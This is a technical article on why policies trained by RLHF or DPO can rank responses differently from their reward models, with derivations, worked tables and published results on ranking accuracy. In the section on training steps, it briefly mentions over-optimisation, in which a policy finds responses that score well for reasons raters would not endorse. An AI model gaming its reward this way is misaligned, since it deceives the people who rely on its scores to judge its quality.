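# Divergence between reward model rankings and the actions of policies trained on them

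## Reward models, value heads and policies

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems towards goals that people can recognise more easily than they can write down. People compare outputs, a neural network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and a second network learns to produce outputs that the first scores highly. Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games. It became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one of several stages in training chat systems.

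The network that scores outputs and the policy that produces them are separate functions, so they can disagree. A trained policy often gives one output a higher probability than another that its own scorer ranks higher. How often this happens and how much it matters depend on exactly which quantities are compared, so these need to be defined.

### The policy and the reward model

A policy is a probability distribution over actions, given the situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes language models in these terms. At each step, a model such as LLaMA assigns a probability to each of about 32,000 tokens. One of them is added to the text, and the longer text becomes the next situation. The probability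 of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Each extra token multiplies that product by a number below one, so a long response has a tiny probability even when every word in it is a natural choice.

A reward model takes a prompt and a finished response and returns a single number. Developers usually build one from a language model by swapping the layer that outputs token probabilities for a small layer that outputs a score. The training data are pairs of responses with a human verdict on each pair. To get from verdicts to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each item has a hidden strength p, and that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If the strength is the exponential of a score r, this becomes

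P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that leads by one point wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by two points wins about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the pairs. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. A single score, such as 3.2, is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another.

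### Training in three steps

The standard method comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper. The team started with the pretrained GPT-3 and about 40 contractors.

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. The result serves as the reference model for what follows.
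2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from the model. Each ranking breaks up into pairs (nine responses give 36), and on these pairs the researchers trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters.
3. On 31,000 further prompts, with no human labels at all, the policy wrote responses and the reward model scored them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusted the policy to earn higher scores.

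In the third step, the training objective also includes a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from the reference model. The policy is trained to maximise the reward model's score minus β times the logarithm of its own probability for the response divided by the reference model's. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which a policy finds responses that score well for reasons the raters would not endorse.

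PPO raises the probability of each token in a response if the response turned out better than expected, and lowers it if the response turned out worse. It compares the new policy's probability for each token with that of the policy that generated the response. Once the ratio has moved far enough from 1 in the intended direction, that token stops contributing to the update. This step trains the policy on its own responses and a number for each, without pairs of responses labeled to show which is better.

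### Actor and critic

To judge whether an action turned out better than expected, PPO uses another network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward. The policy is called the actor, hence the name actor-critic training. The critic's output layer, the value head, estimates V(s), the total reward still to come from situation s if the current policy continues from there. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in s and then following the current policy. V is the average of Q over the actions, weighted by the policy's probabilities. The difference Q − V, called the advantage, measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

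The value function V, or critic, estimates the reward the current policy will earn, though it is easily mistaken for a statement of the system's goals. Ouyang and colleagues initialised their value function from the reward model, so the two networks start with the same weights, but they are trained differently. The reward model is trained on human comparisons and then stays fixed while the policy trains. The critic is trained by regression on what the policy's own attempts have earned, and as Lambert stresses, those targets change as the policy changes.

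V is a forecast of how well the current policy will do, not a set of preferences over outputs, so it can change even when the rewards don't. Suppose a half-written answer can end in one of two ways, one worth 1 point and the other worth 0. If the policy picks each ending half the time, V is 0.5. If the policy picks the good ending nine times in ten after some training, V rises to 0.9, though each ending is still worth the same number of points.

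The value head's estimate, V, does not by itself rank the actions open to the policy, because it gives one number for the whole situation. Ranking actions requires either Q, which gives a value for each action, or V for each of the situations the actions lead to. The second option is easy in text generation, because adding a given token to a text has only one possible result. The ranking still depends on how the current policy behaves, so an opening word that could lead to an excellent answer gets a low value if the policy usually writes the rest badly. In RLHF, V normally predicts the reward after the KL penalty is subtracted, so it also reflects distance from the reference model.

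Many recent systems have no critic. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, samples several responses to each prompt and uses their average score as the expected score. The scores come from a reward model or an automatic check of the answer. A language model trained with GRPO therefore has no value head that could diverge from its policy.

### The expectation under test

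Reward model scores are numbers, so the rankings they produce are transitive. If a reward model scores A above B and B above C, it also scores A above C. Training pushes the policy towards higher-scoring outputs, so it seems that the finished policy should choose by the same order, and therefore transitively.

It is reasonable to expect preference training to teach a model to give preferred outputs a higher likelihood than less preferred ones. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this view "conventional wisdom" and lists several algorithms built with that aim.

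The first half of the argument is undisputed arithmetic. The second half, that the policy inherits the reward model's ranking, is a claim about the effects of training and could be false. The KL penalty penalizes the policy for departing from the reference model's likelihoods, regardless of how the reward model ranks the outputs. The policy is also a probability distribution, so a single low-scoring answer is weak evidence that the policy ranks that answer first. For example, a policy that produces the better of two outputs 70% of the time and the worse one 30% of the time ranks them correctly.

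### Reading a ranking off a policy

Researchers can read a reward model's ranking from its scores, but they have to get a policy's ranking from other sources, and they have used at least four.

The most direct way to rank responses with a policy is by total likelihood, the product of the token probabilities. The policy samples from this distribution, but ranking by it heavily penalizes long responses. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens gives an average per token and removes most of that penalty. However, Chen and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to sample from the averaged version, so it gives a ranking that the policy does not act on.

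One can also sample responses from the policy and count them. For exact strings, this only estimates the total likelihood, and a long paragraph rarely repeats in any practical number of samples. In practice, people count kinds of response, such as refusals or correct answers, or have a judge compare the samples with another model's. A thousand paraphrases, each very improbable, can together make up most of a policy's output, so counting kinds of response can reverse the order suggested by the likelihoods of single strings.

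The fourth source is the answer a model gives when prompted to choose from a list of options. *RankAlign* (2025) calls the difference between this and ordinary writing the generator-validator gap. A model acting as a generator has to find an answer in a combinatorially large set, while one acting as a validator selects from a short list or labels a given answer as correct or incorrect. The two tasks use different prompts and put probability on different tokens, and their results need not match.

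### Three yardsticks

A ranking from any source can agree or disagree with the policy's own scorer, with human labels, or with true outcomes such as games won and tests passed. Much confusion comes from treating disagreement with one of these as disagreement with another.

The contractors who labelled Ouyang and colleagues' training data agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models predicted the choices of the labellers whose data they were trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 70%. On pairs like these, a policy that always followed its reward model would still contradict nearly three in ten human choices.

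Human labels also depend on the instructions labellers receive. In the same project, labellers prioritised helpfulness to the user when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. True outcomes, such as whether code passes a test suite, do not have this problem, but many tasks, such as writing a condolence letter, lack them.

Chen and colleagues distinguish two measures that recur in the literature. Ranking accuracy is the share of labelled pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher likelihood. Reward accuracy is the share in which the scorer gives it the higher score. Both measure agreement with human labels, so neither directly compares the policy with its scorer, but together they limit how often the policy and scorer can disagree. If reward accuracy is 72% and ranking accuracy is 50% on the same set of pairs, the policy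 and scorer disagree on at least 22% of the pairs and at most 78%.

### One pair, several answers

Chen and colleagues give a pair of replies from a public dataset of conversations that shows how much these readings can differ. After asking about VPN services, a user says they will check one on the review site Trustpilot. One reply is "You're welcome." The other is about 150 words of advice on comparing VPNs, in which the assistant says it cannot recommend specific services and then recommends one. The human labeller preferred the long reply.

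The reference model, a 2.8-billion-parameter version of the open model Pythia, favoured the short reply, "You're welcome.", by 457.6 nats (units of natural logarithm), so it gave that reply a probability around 10^199 times as high as the other.

Nearly all of the 457.6-nat gap in total likelihood comes from length, since the long reply has roughly 190 tokens and the short one about four. If the model gave the short reply a probability of one in a hundred, the short reply would average about −1.2 nats per token and the long one −2.4, so the short reply would still rank higher. If the probability were one in 100,000, the averages would be about −2.9 and −2.5, and the long reply would rank higher, although the gap in total likelihood would be the same. Most samples from the model might also be long advice in other words, even though the exact words "You're welcome." would appear far more often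 than that exact paragraph. If a prompt showed the model both replies as options 1 and 2, its answer would depend on the probabilities of those two labels, which the likelihoods of the replies do not determine.

The measures also give different results for the VPN pair. Chen and colleagues later trained the model by direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the comparisons without a separate reward model. Its implicit reward is β times the change in the policy's log-probability relative to the reference model. After training, the loss on this pair averaged 3.05 over three runs. A loss above 0.69 means that the implicit reward ranks the rejected reply higher. The policy and scorer therefore very probably agreed, and both disagreed with the rater. Measuring agreement with the labels would count this as an error by the policy, while comparing the policy with its scorer would not. It is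 unclear whether the rater was right, since the user had not asked for anything more.

*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) gave an early statement of the general problem, which it called "objective mismatch". The term comes from model-based reinforcement learning, where a system learns to predict its surroundings and uses the predictions to act, and where training for accurate predictions is not the same as training for good control. The paper argues that the reward model, the policy and the evaluations in RLHF are numerically decoupled. Developers commonly take a rising reward score as a sign that the model is improving, but the correlation between the two is unproven. This is a position paper with no measurements of its own, and its main concern is whether the reward score tracks the quality that users get. Whether a policy ranks its outputs in the same order as its reward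 model is a narrower question, which the mathematics of the training objective partly answers.

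## What the training objective predicts about a policy's ranking

The objective used in RLHF has an exact solution, so we can work out how a perfectly trained policy would rank any two outputs and compare that order with the reward model's. The KL penalty often makes the two orders differ, even with unlimited data and computing power.

### The best policy under the objective

For a prompt x, let π(y|x) be the policy's probability of writing response y, π_ref(y|x) the reference model's probability, and r(x, y) the reward model's score. In these symbols, training maximises

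E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average E runs over responses that the policy itself writes. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the same responses, and it is zero only when the two distributions match.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the solution in a few steps.

1. Put both terms inside one average. The quantity to maximise becomes E[r − β log(π / π_ref)].
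2. Divide by −β, which turns the maximum into a minimum. The quantity to minimise is E[log(π / π_ref) − r/β].
3. Move the reward inside the logarithm. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the quantity equals E[log(π / (π_ref · exp(r/β)))].
4. The product π_ref · exp(r/β) is not a probability distribution, because its sum over all responses is some number Z(x) and not 1. Dividing it by Z(x) gives a proper distribution, π*. The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x).
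5. Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reference model and the rewards, but not on π. Only the KL term can change, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*.

The best policy is therefore

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula in a different way and describes the result as the base policy exponentially tilted by the reward. The derivation assumes that π can be any distribution, but a neural network may not be able to represent every distribution.

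When two responses to the same prompt are compared, Z(x) cancels:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β).

The optimal policy's odds of producing response A rather than B equal the reference model's odds times exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β), where r is the reward. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model's odds as the prior. The policy ranks A above B only if A's reward exceeds B's by more than β · ln(π_ref(B) / π_ref(A)). If the reference model assigns both responses the same probability, the policy agrees with the reward model at every β. Otherwise, the lead in reward that A needs depends on β.

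### A worked example

Suppose response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, while the reference model gives A a probability of 0.02 and B a probability of 0.40. The reference model therefore favours B by 20 to 1. A's one-point lead in score multiplies its odds against B by exp(1/β). At β = 0.5 the multiplier is e², or about 7.4, so a perfectly trained policy still favours B by about 2.7 to 1. The policy favours A only when β is below 1/ln 20, or about 0.33.

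The actual probabilities also depend on the other responses, which share the remaining 0.58. If they all score 0, the best policies are as follows.

| β | Multiplier on A's odds against B | A | B | All others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | none | 2.0% | 40.0% | 58.0% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 8.1% | 59.9% | 32.0% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 23.6% | 63.9% | 12.5% |
| 0.25 | 55 | 72.7% | 26.6% | 0.7% |
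| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.9% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

At β = 0.5, training makes B more common, although the reward model scores A higher. B still scores above the reference model's average of 0.44.

The best policy under the training objective doesn't always write A, the top-scoring output. At β = 0.5, a policy that did would get a reward of 2 and a penalty of 0.5 · ln 50, or 1.96, for a net value of 0.04. This is worse than the untrained reference model, which nets 0.44. Always writing B nets 0.54, and the mixture in the table nets 0.77.

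### The size of β and the length of the text

A value of β means little unless the scale of the rewards is known, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Published values vary widely. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in one experiment, while *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses 0.01 when training for image generation and 0.02 for image editing.

At β = 0.01, a one-point reward lead multiplies the odds by e^100, or about 10^43. That is far more than enough to decide the order of A and B above, but for long texts the reference model's odds can be just as extreme. In the VPN example, the reference model favoured "You're welcome." over the long reply by 457.6 nats. To reverse that order, the long reply would need a reward lead of 457.6 times β, which is 4.6 points at β = 0.01 and 46 points at β = 0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 4.6 points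 means that 99% of raters prefer the long reply, and a lead of 46 points means that all but about one in 10^20 do.

The result is different for kinds of response than for individual strings. If all the responses in a group have the same score, the best policy's total probability for the group is the group's total under the reference model, multiplied by the same exponential and divided by Z(x). Many improbable paraphrases can add up to a large total, so a policy can rank many pairs of individual strings differently from its reward model and still produce the kind of response the reward model scores higher nearly every time.

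Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, so that the policy does not settle on a single high-scoring answer. On this view, some disagreement with the reward model is useful, because its scores are estimates that become less accurate far from the reference model's usual output. The argument's weakness is that the reference model may give B a higher probability than A only because B is short or common, and the penalty then favours B as much as it would if the difference reflected quality. Developers usually choose one β for a whole training run rather than deciding for each prompt whether B should beat A.

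### The implicit reward in DPO

The formula for the best policy also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

In practice nobody can compute Z(x), which is a sum over every possible response. It is the same for both responses to a prompt, however, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores. Substituting the formula into that model removes Z(x) and leaves

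P(A beats B) = σ(β log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B) / π_ref(B))).

DPO trains the policy on this equation directly, without sampling from the policy. The loss is the one used for reward models, −log σ(chosen − rejected), with the implicit reward β · log(π / π_ref) in place of the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues prove that dropping the Z(x) term loses no generality, because adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes neither the best policy nor the predictions about raters.

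In the worked example at β = 0.5, the implicit reward is 0.5 · ln(0.236 / 0.02) = 1.23 for A and 0.5 · ln(0.639 / 0.40) = 0.23 for B. A leads by one point, as it did under the original reward model, yet the policy generates B 2.7 times as often as A. The implicit reward depends on the ratio of a response's probability after training to its probability before, so A scores higher even though its final probability, which determines how often the policy generates it, is lower.

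The same distinction affects how DPO learns. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues show that the size of the update is proportional to σ(implicit reward of the rejected response − implicit reward of the chosen one). This factor is 0.5 at the start of training and falls to about 0.05 once the chosen response's implicit reward is 3 higher. By then, learning on that pair has almost stopped, even if the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability.

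Chen and colleagues distinguish a DPO model's reward accuracy, which is based on the ratio of its probabilities to the reference model's, from its ranking accuracy, which is based on the policy's own probabilities. They consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because people sample from the policy, not the ratio. A DPO model can have high reward accuracy and still be more likely to generate the responses that its implicit reward ranks lower.

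A DPO policy is always the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, even halfway through training, because the implicit reward is defined from the policy. Any difference in how the two rank responses comes from the reference model. If training has gone badly, the implicit reward ranks responses differently from the raters.

### Votes in place of scores

Chen and colleagues rewrite the optimum in terms of human votes. Let α be the share of raters who prefer A to B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds α / (1 − α) equal exp(r(A) − r(B)), so their Theorem 3.1 states that

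π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · (α / (1 − α))^(1/β).

The result covers both DPO and RLHF with a perfect reward model. It assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, that α is the true share in the population, and that the network can represent the solution.

In the worked example, a one-point lead corresponds to 73% of raters preferring A. At β = 0.5, the policy would rank A first only if more than 82% of raters preferred it. The threshold is 95% at β = 1 and 57% at β = 0.1. If the whole population preferred A, the ratio would be infinite and the reference model would not matter. Chen and colleagues warn against treating a single recorded vote as a unanimous preference, since one rater's choice is weak evidence about the population.

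Chen and colleagues use the theorem to define idealized ranking accuracy, the share of labelled pairs for which the right-hand side, with the preferred response in place of A, is greater than 1. This is the ranking accuracy that perfect training would produce. Computing it requires individual votes, but most datasets publish only one label for each pair. Chen and colleagues used a validation set from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions and responses, with four votes on each pair. They treated unanimous votes as if one rater in a thousand disagreed.

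Excluding ties, each vote is either three to one or unanimous. A three-to-one vote can offset a deficit of 1.1/β nats in the reference model, and a unanimous vote can offset 6.9/β nats. These limits are 11 and 69 nats at β = 0.1, and 0.1 and 0.7 nats at β = 10.

Chen and colleagues did not know the β behind every model, so they calculated the idealized accuracy at five values from 0.01 to 10. For four released chat models, the median across those values was between 93% and 99% on total likelihood, while their actual accuracy was 40% to 42%. The lowest idealized figures are hard to reconcile with the formula. At β = 10, even a unanimous vote offsets less than one nat, so the idealized accuracy should be close to the reference model's own. Zephyr's reference model ranked 41.5% of pairs correctly, but Zephyr's lowest idealized accuracy is 90%. Both figures could be right only if about half of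 all pairs were within a nat of a tie, which is unlikely for responses of several sentences. The general conclusion that small values of β permit high accuracy does follow from the formula. How much of the gap between idealized and actual accuracy counts as failed training depends on the β each developer used.

### Training that stops short

Real training ends before it reaches π*. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) rewrites the objective in a way that isolates the shortfall:

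objective(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the best achievable value, and the second is how far the policy falls short of it. In the worked example at β = 0.5, the best value is 0.77. A policy that always wrote B would fall short by 0.5 · ln(1 / 0.639), or 0.22, which gives the value of 0.54 found earlier.

The KL term weights each response by how often the policy writes it. If the policy gives two paragraphs probabilities of 10^−60 and 10^−70, having them in the wrong order has no measurable effect on the objective. Reinforcement learning on the policy's own samples therefore does almost nothing directly to correct the order of responses that the policy never produces. Many of the pairs in preference datasets come from other models, and whether the policy orders such pairs correctly depends on how its training generalises.

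One cause of slow progress is a reward model that gives nearly equal scores to the responses the current policy is likely to write. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the variance of these scores, which they call reward variance. It depends on the gaps between the scores, while accuracy depends only on their order. If a reward model ranks the likely responses perfectly but scores them all between 0.700 and 0.701, none of them beats the average by much, so PPO and similar algorithms hardly change the policy.

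Razin and colleagues prove that as reward variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. Low variance makes both the gradient and its rate of change small, so training cannot quickly leave the flat region.

A second theorem shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while training with one that ranks nearly every pair wrong can raise it quickly. The inaccurate model only has to give a much higher score to one truly good response that the policy already produces occasionally. Both theorems assume exact gradients, and the second also assumes a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response.

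To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with several reward models on the same scale, using a strong existing reward model as the true reward. Five learned models agreed with the true reward on 59% to 66% of pairs sampled from the initial policy, and their reward variance ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. The researchers made another model by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order, which gave it 100% accuracy but a variance of only 0.11. Training on this model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned model could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, which had a variance of 0.26.

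After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The average of the two measures had a stronger correlation than either alone, at 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. As they acknowledge, the negative correlation with accuracy shouldn't be taken as a general rule. Accuracy matters more as training continues, because under an inaccurate reward model the true reward levels off sooner and may fall.

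The experiment measured rewards, not rankings, but a policy that has barely moved should keep roughly the same ranking as its reference model, however its reward model ranks the responses. Squeezing the scores together while β stays fixed is equivalent to raising β, so it also moves the optimum closer to the reference model. A policy trained on squeezed scores can therefore resemble its reference model both because training was slow and because the optimum was closer to it.

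### Small β, collapse and the policy cliff

Lowering β can bring a policy's ranking closer to its scorer's, but it may also narrow the range of answers the policy gives. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for all others. When β is small, the optimal policy spreads its probability over all valid outputs in the same proportions as the reference model. A real network may be unable to represent that distribution, though it can easily learn to repeat one valid answer. At small β, any gain in the share of outputs that are valid outweighs closeness to the reference model, so the paper makes the qualitative prediction that training tends towards a policy that writes only a few of the valid outputs. Such a policy would rank one answer far above others with the same score.

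*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimal policy gives some probability to every output the reference model can produce, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. But the theorem applies only to the exact optimum, and even there the probability can be very small. In the worked example at β = 0.1, all the outputs other than A and B together get about 6 in 100 million. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to collapse to maximising expected reward itself. The KL penalty only counteracts that pressure, and developers have to tune it carefully.

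A small β also makes the best policy sensitive to tiny changes in reward. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, analyses the case with no penalty, where an optimal policy chooses only among the highest-valued actions. If two actions tie for the highest value, an arbitrarily small bonus for one makes it the only optimal choice. A policy that split its probability evenly among m tied actions then has to move (m − 1)/m of it to the action with the bonus, which is half for two actions and 90% for ten.

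To prove this, Xu adds a small amount ε to the Q-value of one tied action and then solves for a reward function that would produce the new values. That reward function differs from the original by at most ε(1 + γ), where γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. The best achievable values shift by a similarly small amount, but the policy changes abruptly.

In one of Xu's examples, the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, so plain text and JSON, a structured data format, earn the same score. Adding a slight bonus for JSON makes it the only optimal format, so the model's style can change abruptly.

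With the KL penalty, the policy shifts continuously as scores change instead of jumping from one response to another. A change of δ in the gap between two responses' scores multiplies the odds between them by exp(δ/β). A bonus of 0.01 for JSON raises its odds by about 10% at β = 0.1, but multiplies them by 2.7 at β = 0.01 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.001. Xu proves a related result for entropy regularisation, which rewards a policy for spreading out its probability. Small changes in reward then cause proportionally small changes in the policy, but the policy behaves more randomly. Xu also describes the KL penalty as a tie-breaker that selects the optimal policy closest to the reference model. This is consistent with the formula, since as β approaches zero the best policy keeps only the top-scoring responses, in the reference model's proportions.

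The jump applies to exactly optimal policies without a penalty, so a partly trained network may not show it. Exact ties are also rare among a learned reward model's scores, though they are common with pass-or-fail checks. Xu's evidence from language models mostly reinterprets other groups' experiments. The result matters most when someone compares a policy with a scorer other than the one that trained it, such as a retrained version of the same reward model, because two scorers can agree to within a hundredth of a point and still have very different best policies.

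### Separating regularisation from failed optimisation

When a separate reward model exists, its developers can test each disagreement between it and the policy. They know β, both scores and the reference model's probabilities, so they can use the formula to calculate the odds that perfect training would produce. In the worked example at β = 0.5, those odds favour B by 2.7 to 1, so a policy with these odds disagrees with the reward model because of regularisation. A policy that favours B by 10 to 1 has fallen short of the optimum, and one that favours A by 3 to 1 has overshot it, even though it agrees with the reward model. At β = 0.2, perfect training would favour A by 7.4 to 1, so any lead for B is a failure to optimise.

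By this test, slow progress under a low-variance reward and collapse onto a few of many equally good answers are both failures of optimisation. A jump at a policy cliff happens because the optimum has moved, so it is neither regularisation nor a failure of optimisation.

DPO's implicit reward always passes the test because it is calculated from the policy, so the comparison has to use raters' votes and Theorem 3.1 instead. Chen and colleagues found that DPO training ends far from the optimum the theorem describes, because when the reference model ranks a pair badly wrong, the loss must fall very low before the order flips.

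## Rankings measured in released language models

Anyone with a released model's weights can compute the probability it assigns to each of two existing answers to a prompt. This requires no sampling and no reward model, so most of the evidence on released models compares their likelihood rankings with human labels. Comparisons between a policy and the reward model used to train it are much rarer.

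### Fourteen open models on six datasets

Chen and colleagues list ranking accuracies for 14 open models on six preference datasets, using a random sample of 1,000 examples from each dataset. The models include GPT-2, released in 2019, and four that had gone through preference training: Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tulu-2-DPO-7B with DPO, and Gemma-7B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat with RLHF. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among these models.

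| Dataset | Source of the answers | Chance | Average per token | Total likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF, helpful (test) | Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter models | 50% | 50–53% | 46–47% |
| AlpacaFarm (validation) | language models | 50% | 50–56% | 39–42% |
| Stanford Human Preferences (test) | Reddit users | 50% | 41–45% | 23–25% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J | language models | 50% | 57–95% | 66–80% |
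| StackExchange | Stack Exchange users | under 50% | 28–33% | 13–23% |
| UltraFeedback | four language models per prompt | 4% | 2–4% | 1–2% |

On StackExchange and UltraFeedback, a model gets credit only if it puts all the answers to a prompt in the right order. UltraFeedback has four answers per prompt, which can be ordered in 24 ways, so guessing succeeds about 4% of the time.

The models do well only on Synthetic Instruct, where the pairs are probably easy to tell apart, since GPT-2 scores 81.5% per token without any preference training. Gemma-7B-IT scores only 57% per token on this dataset, while its base model, Gemma-7B, scores 93%, so whatever training Google added made this ranking worse.

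Preference training left most of the other figures almost unchanged. On AlpacaFarm, Zephyr scored 54.5% per token before DPO and 54.3% after it, and Tulu 2 went from 53.2% to 53.4%. Llama 2's base model scored 53.0% and its chat version 53.4%. With about 1,000 examples, the margin of error is about three points, so these differences are indistinguishable from zero. Many individual pairs could still have flipped in opposite directions and cancelled out in the average.

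Zephyr's result on UltraFeedback is the most informative because its developers trained it on that dataset with DPO. Its per-token accuracy was 2.7% before DPO and 3.5% after, still below chance.

### Why total likelihood falls below chance

A random ranking would score 50% on pairs. Total likelihood scores about 46% on HH-RLHF, 40% on AlpacaFarm and 24% on the Reddit data, so the models tend to give higher total likelihood to the answers people liked less. Chen and colleagues point to length as the explanation. Raters usually prefer the longer answer, and total likelihood penalises length, as in the VPN example.

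The 14 AlpacaFarm totals all lie between 39.1% and 42.1%, even though the models differ greatly in ability. GPT-2 ties with Llama-2-7B-Chat at 40.2%. Answer length could explain the narrow range, because a model that always ranked the shorter answer first would score 40% if raters preferred the longer answer in 60% of pairs.

Averaging per token removes most of this handicap and raises the AlpacaFarm scores to between 50% and 56%, which is still weak. On the Reddit test data, the averaged scores stay below chance, at 41% to 45%, although they reach 56% to 60% on the same dataset's training split. GPT-2 shows the same jump between splits as the newer models, so the cause is probably a difference between the two sets of pairs.

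### The gap between actual and idealized accuracy

For the four preference-trained models, Chen and colleagues set the AlpacaFarm figures beside the median idealized ranking accuracy.

| Model | Per token | Median idealized, per token | Total | Median idealized, total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
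| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

The difference between the actual and idealized figures, called the alignment gap, ranges from 19 points (Gemma, per token) to 59 points (Llama 2, total likelihood).

The per-token gaps are hard to justify from the theory. The formula for the best policy predicts a ratio of total likelihoods, but Chen and colleagues used per-token averages and kept the term for the raters' votes at full size. For example, two 200-token answers whose total log-likelihoods differ by 40 nats have averages that differ by 0.2. At β = 1, a three-to-one vote for the less likely answer adds 1.1 nats, which is too little to reverse the order of the totals. The vote's per-token share, about 0.005 nats, is also too small to reverse the order of the averages. But adding the full 1.1 nats to the averages appears to reverse their order. The idealized per-token accuracies are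 therefore probably too high.

The gaps in total likelihood don't have this problem, though they still depend on each developer's β.

### Human labels and other people's text

The survey compares policies with raters, not with the reward models that trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT, so it only loosely bounds how often those policies disagree with their reward models. The labels also differ in kind, since GPT-4 supplied those for UltraFeedback, while the Reddit labels mark an answer as preferred if it got more upvotes despite being posted later.

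Most of the answers in the survey came from other models or from people on the internet, and reinforcement learning does little to change how a policy ranks text it would not write itself. The survey is a fairer test of DPO, which trains on text from other sources, but only where the test pairs resemble the training pairs.

### Likelihood and choice

Ranking two given texts by their likelihood under a language model differs from having the model choose between them. The model generates text one token at a time without comparing finished answers, and for most pairs in these datasets it would almost never generate either answer.

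Likelihood also depends on how common a string is. If the question asks for a flightless bird, a model may give "chicken" a higher probability than "cassowary" partly because "chicken" is a more common word. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) tests two corrections. One subtracts the answer's log-probability without the question from its log-probability with the question, which measures how much the question raised it. The other subtracts the answer's score under a negative prompt. Both better indicate which answer the model associates with the question, but the model samples from the uncorrected probabilities.

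Ordinary sampling does not follow the average log-probability per token, but *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) treats that average as approximately the quantity that guides generation. This is reasonable for beam search, which keeps several partial texts and often ranks them by the average, and for multiple-choice tests that score each option the same way.

One could instead ask the model which answers are correct. *RankAlign* takes a range of candidate answers to each question, not just those the model sampled, and correlates the model's log-odds of producing an answer with its log-odds of judging it correct. But this compares two uses of one language model and involves no reward model.

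### Reward models tested on policies' own outputs

*It Takes Two* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports a mismatch of 35% to 40% between the reward model's and human annotators' judgments of text that policies had written. The paper, however, describes this as a discrepancy between the reward model and the policy.

In one study using Llama 2 7B and questions from Stack Exchange, researchers varied the amount of training data to make ten starting policies and ten reward models of different quality, then ran RLHF on every pairing. Better starting policies and reward models generally gave better results, but beyond a certain quality further improvements in either made no difference.

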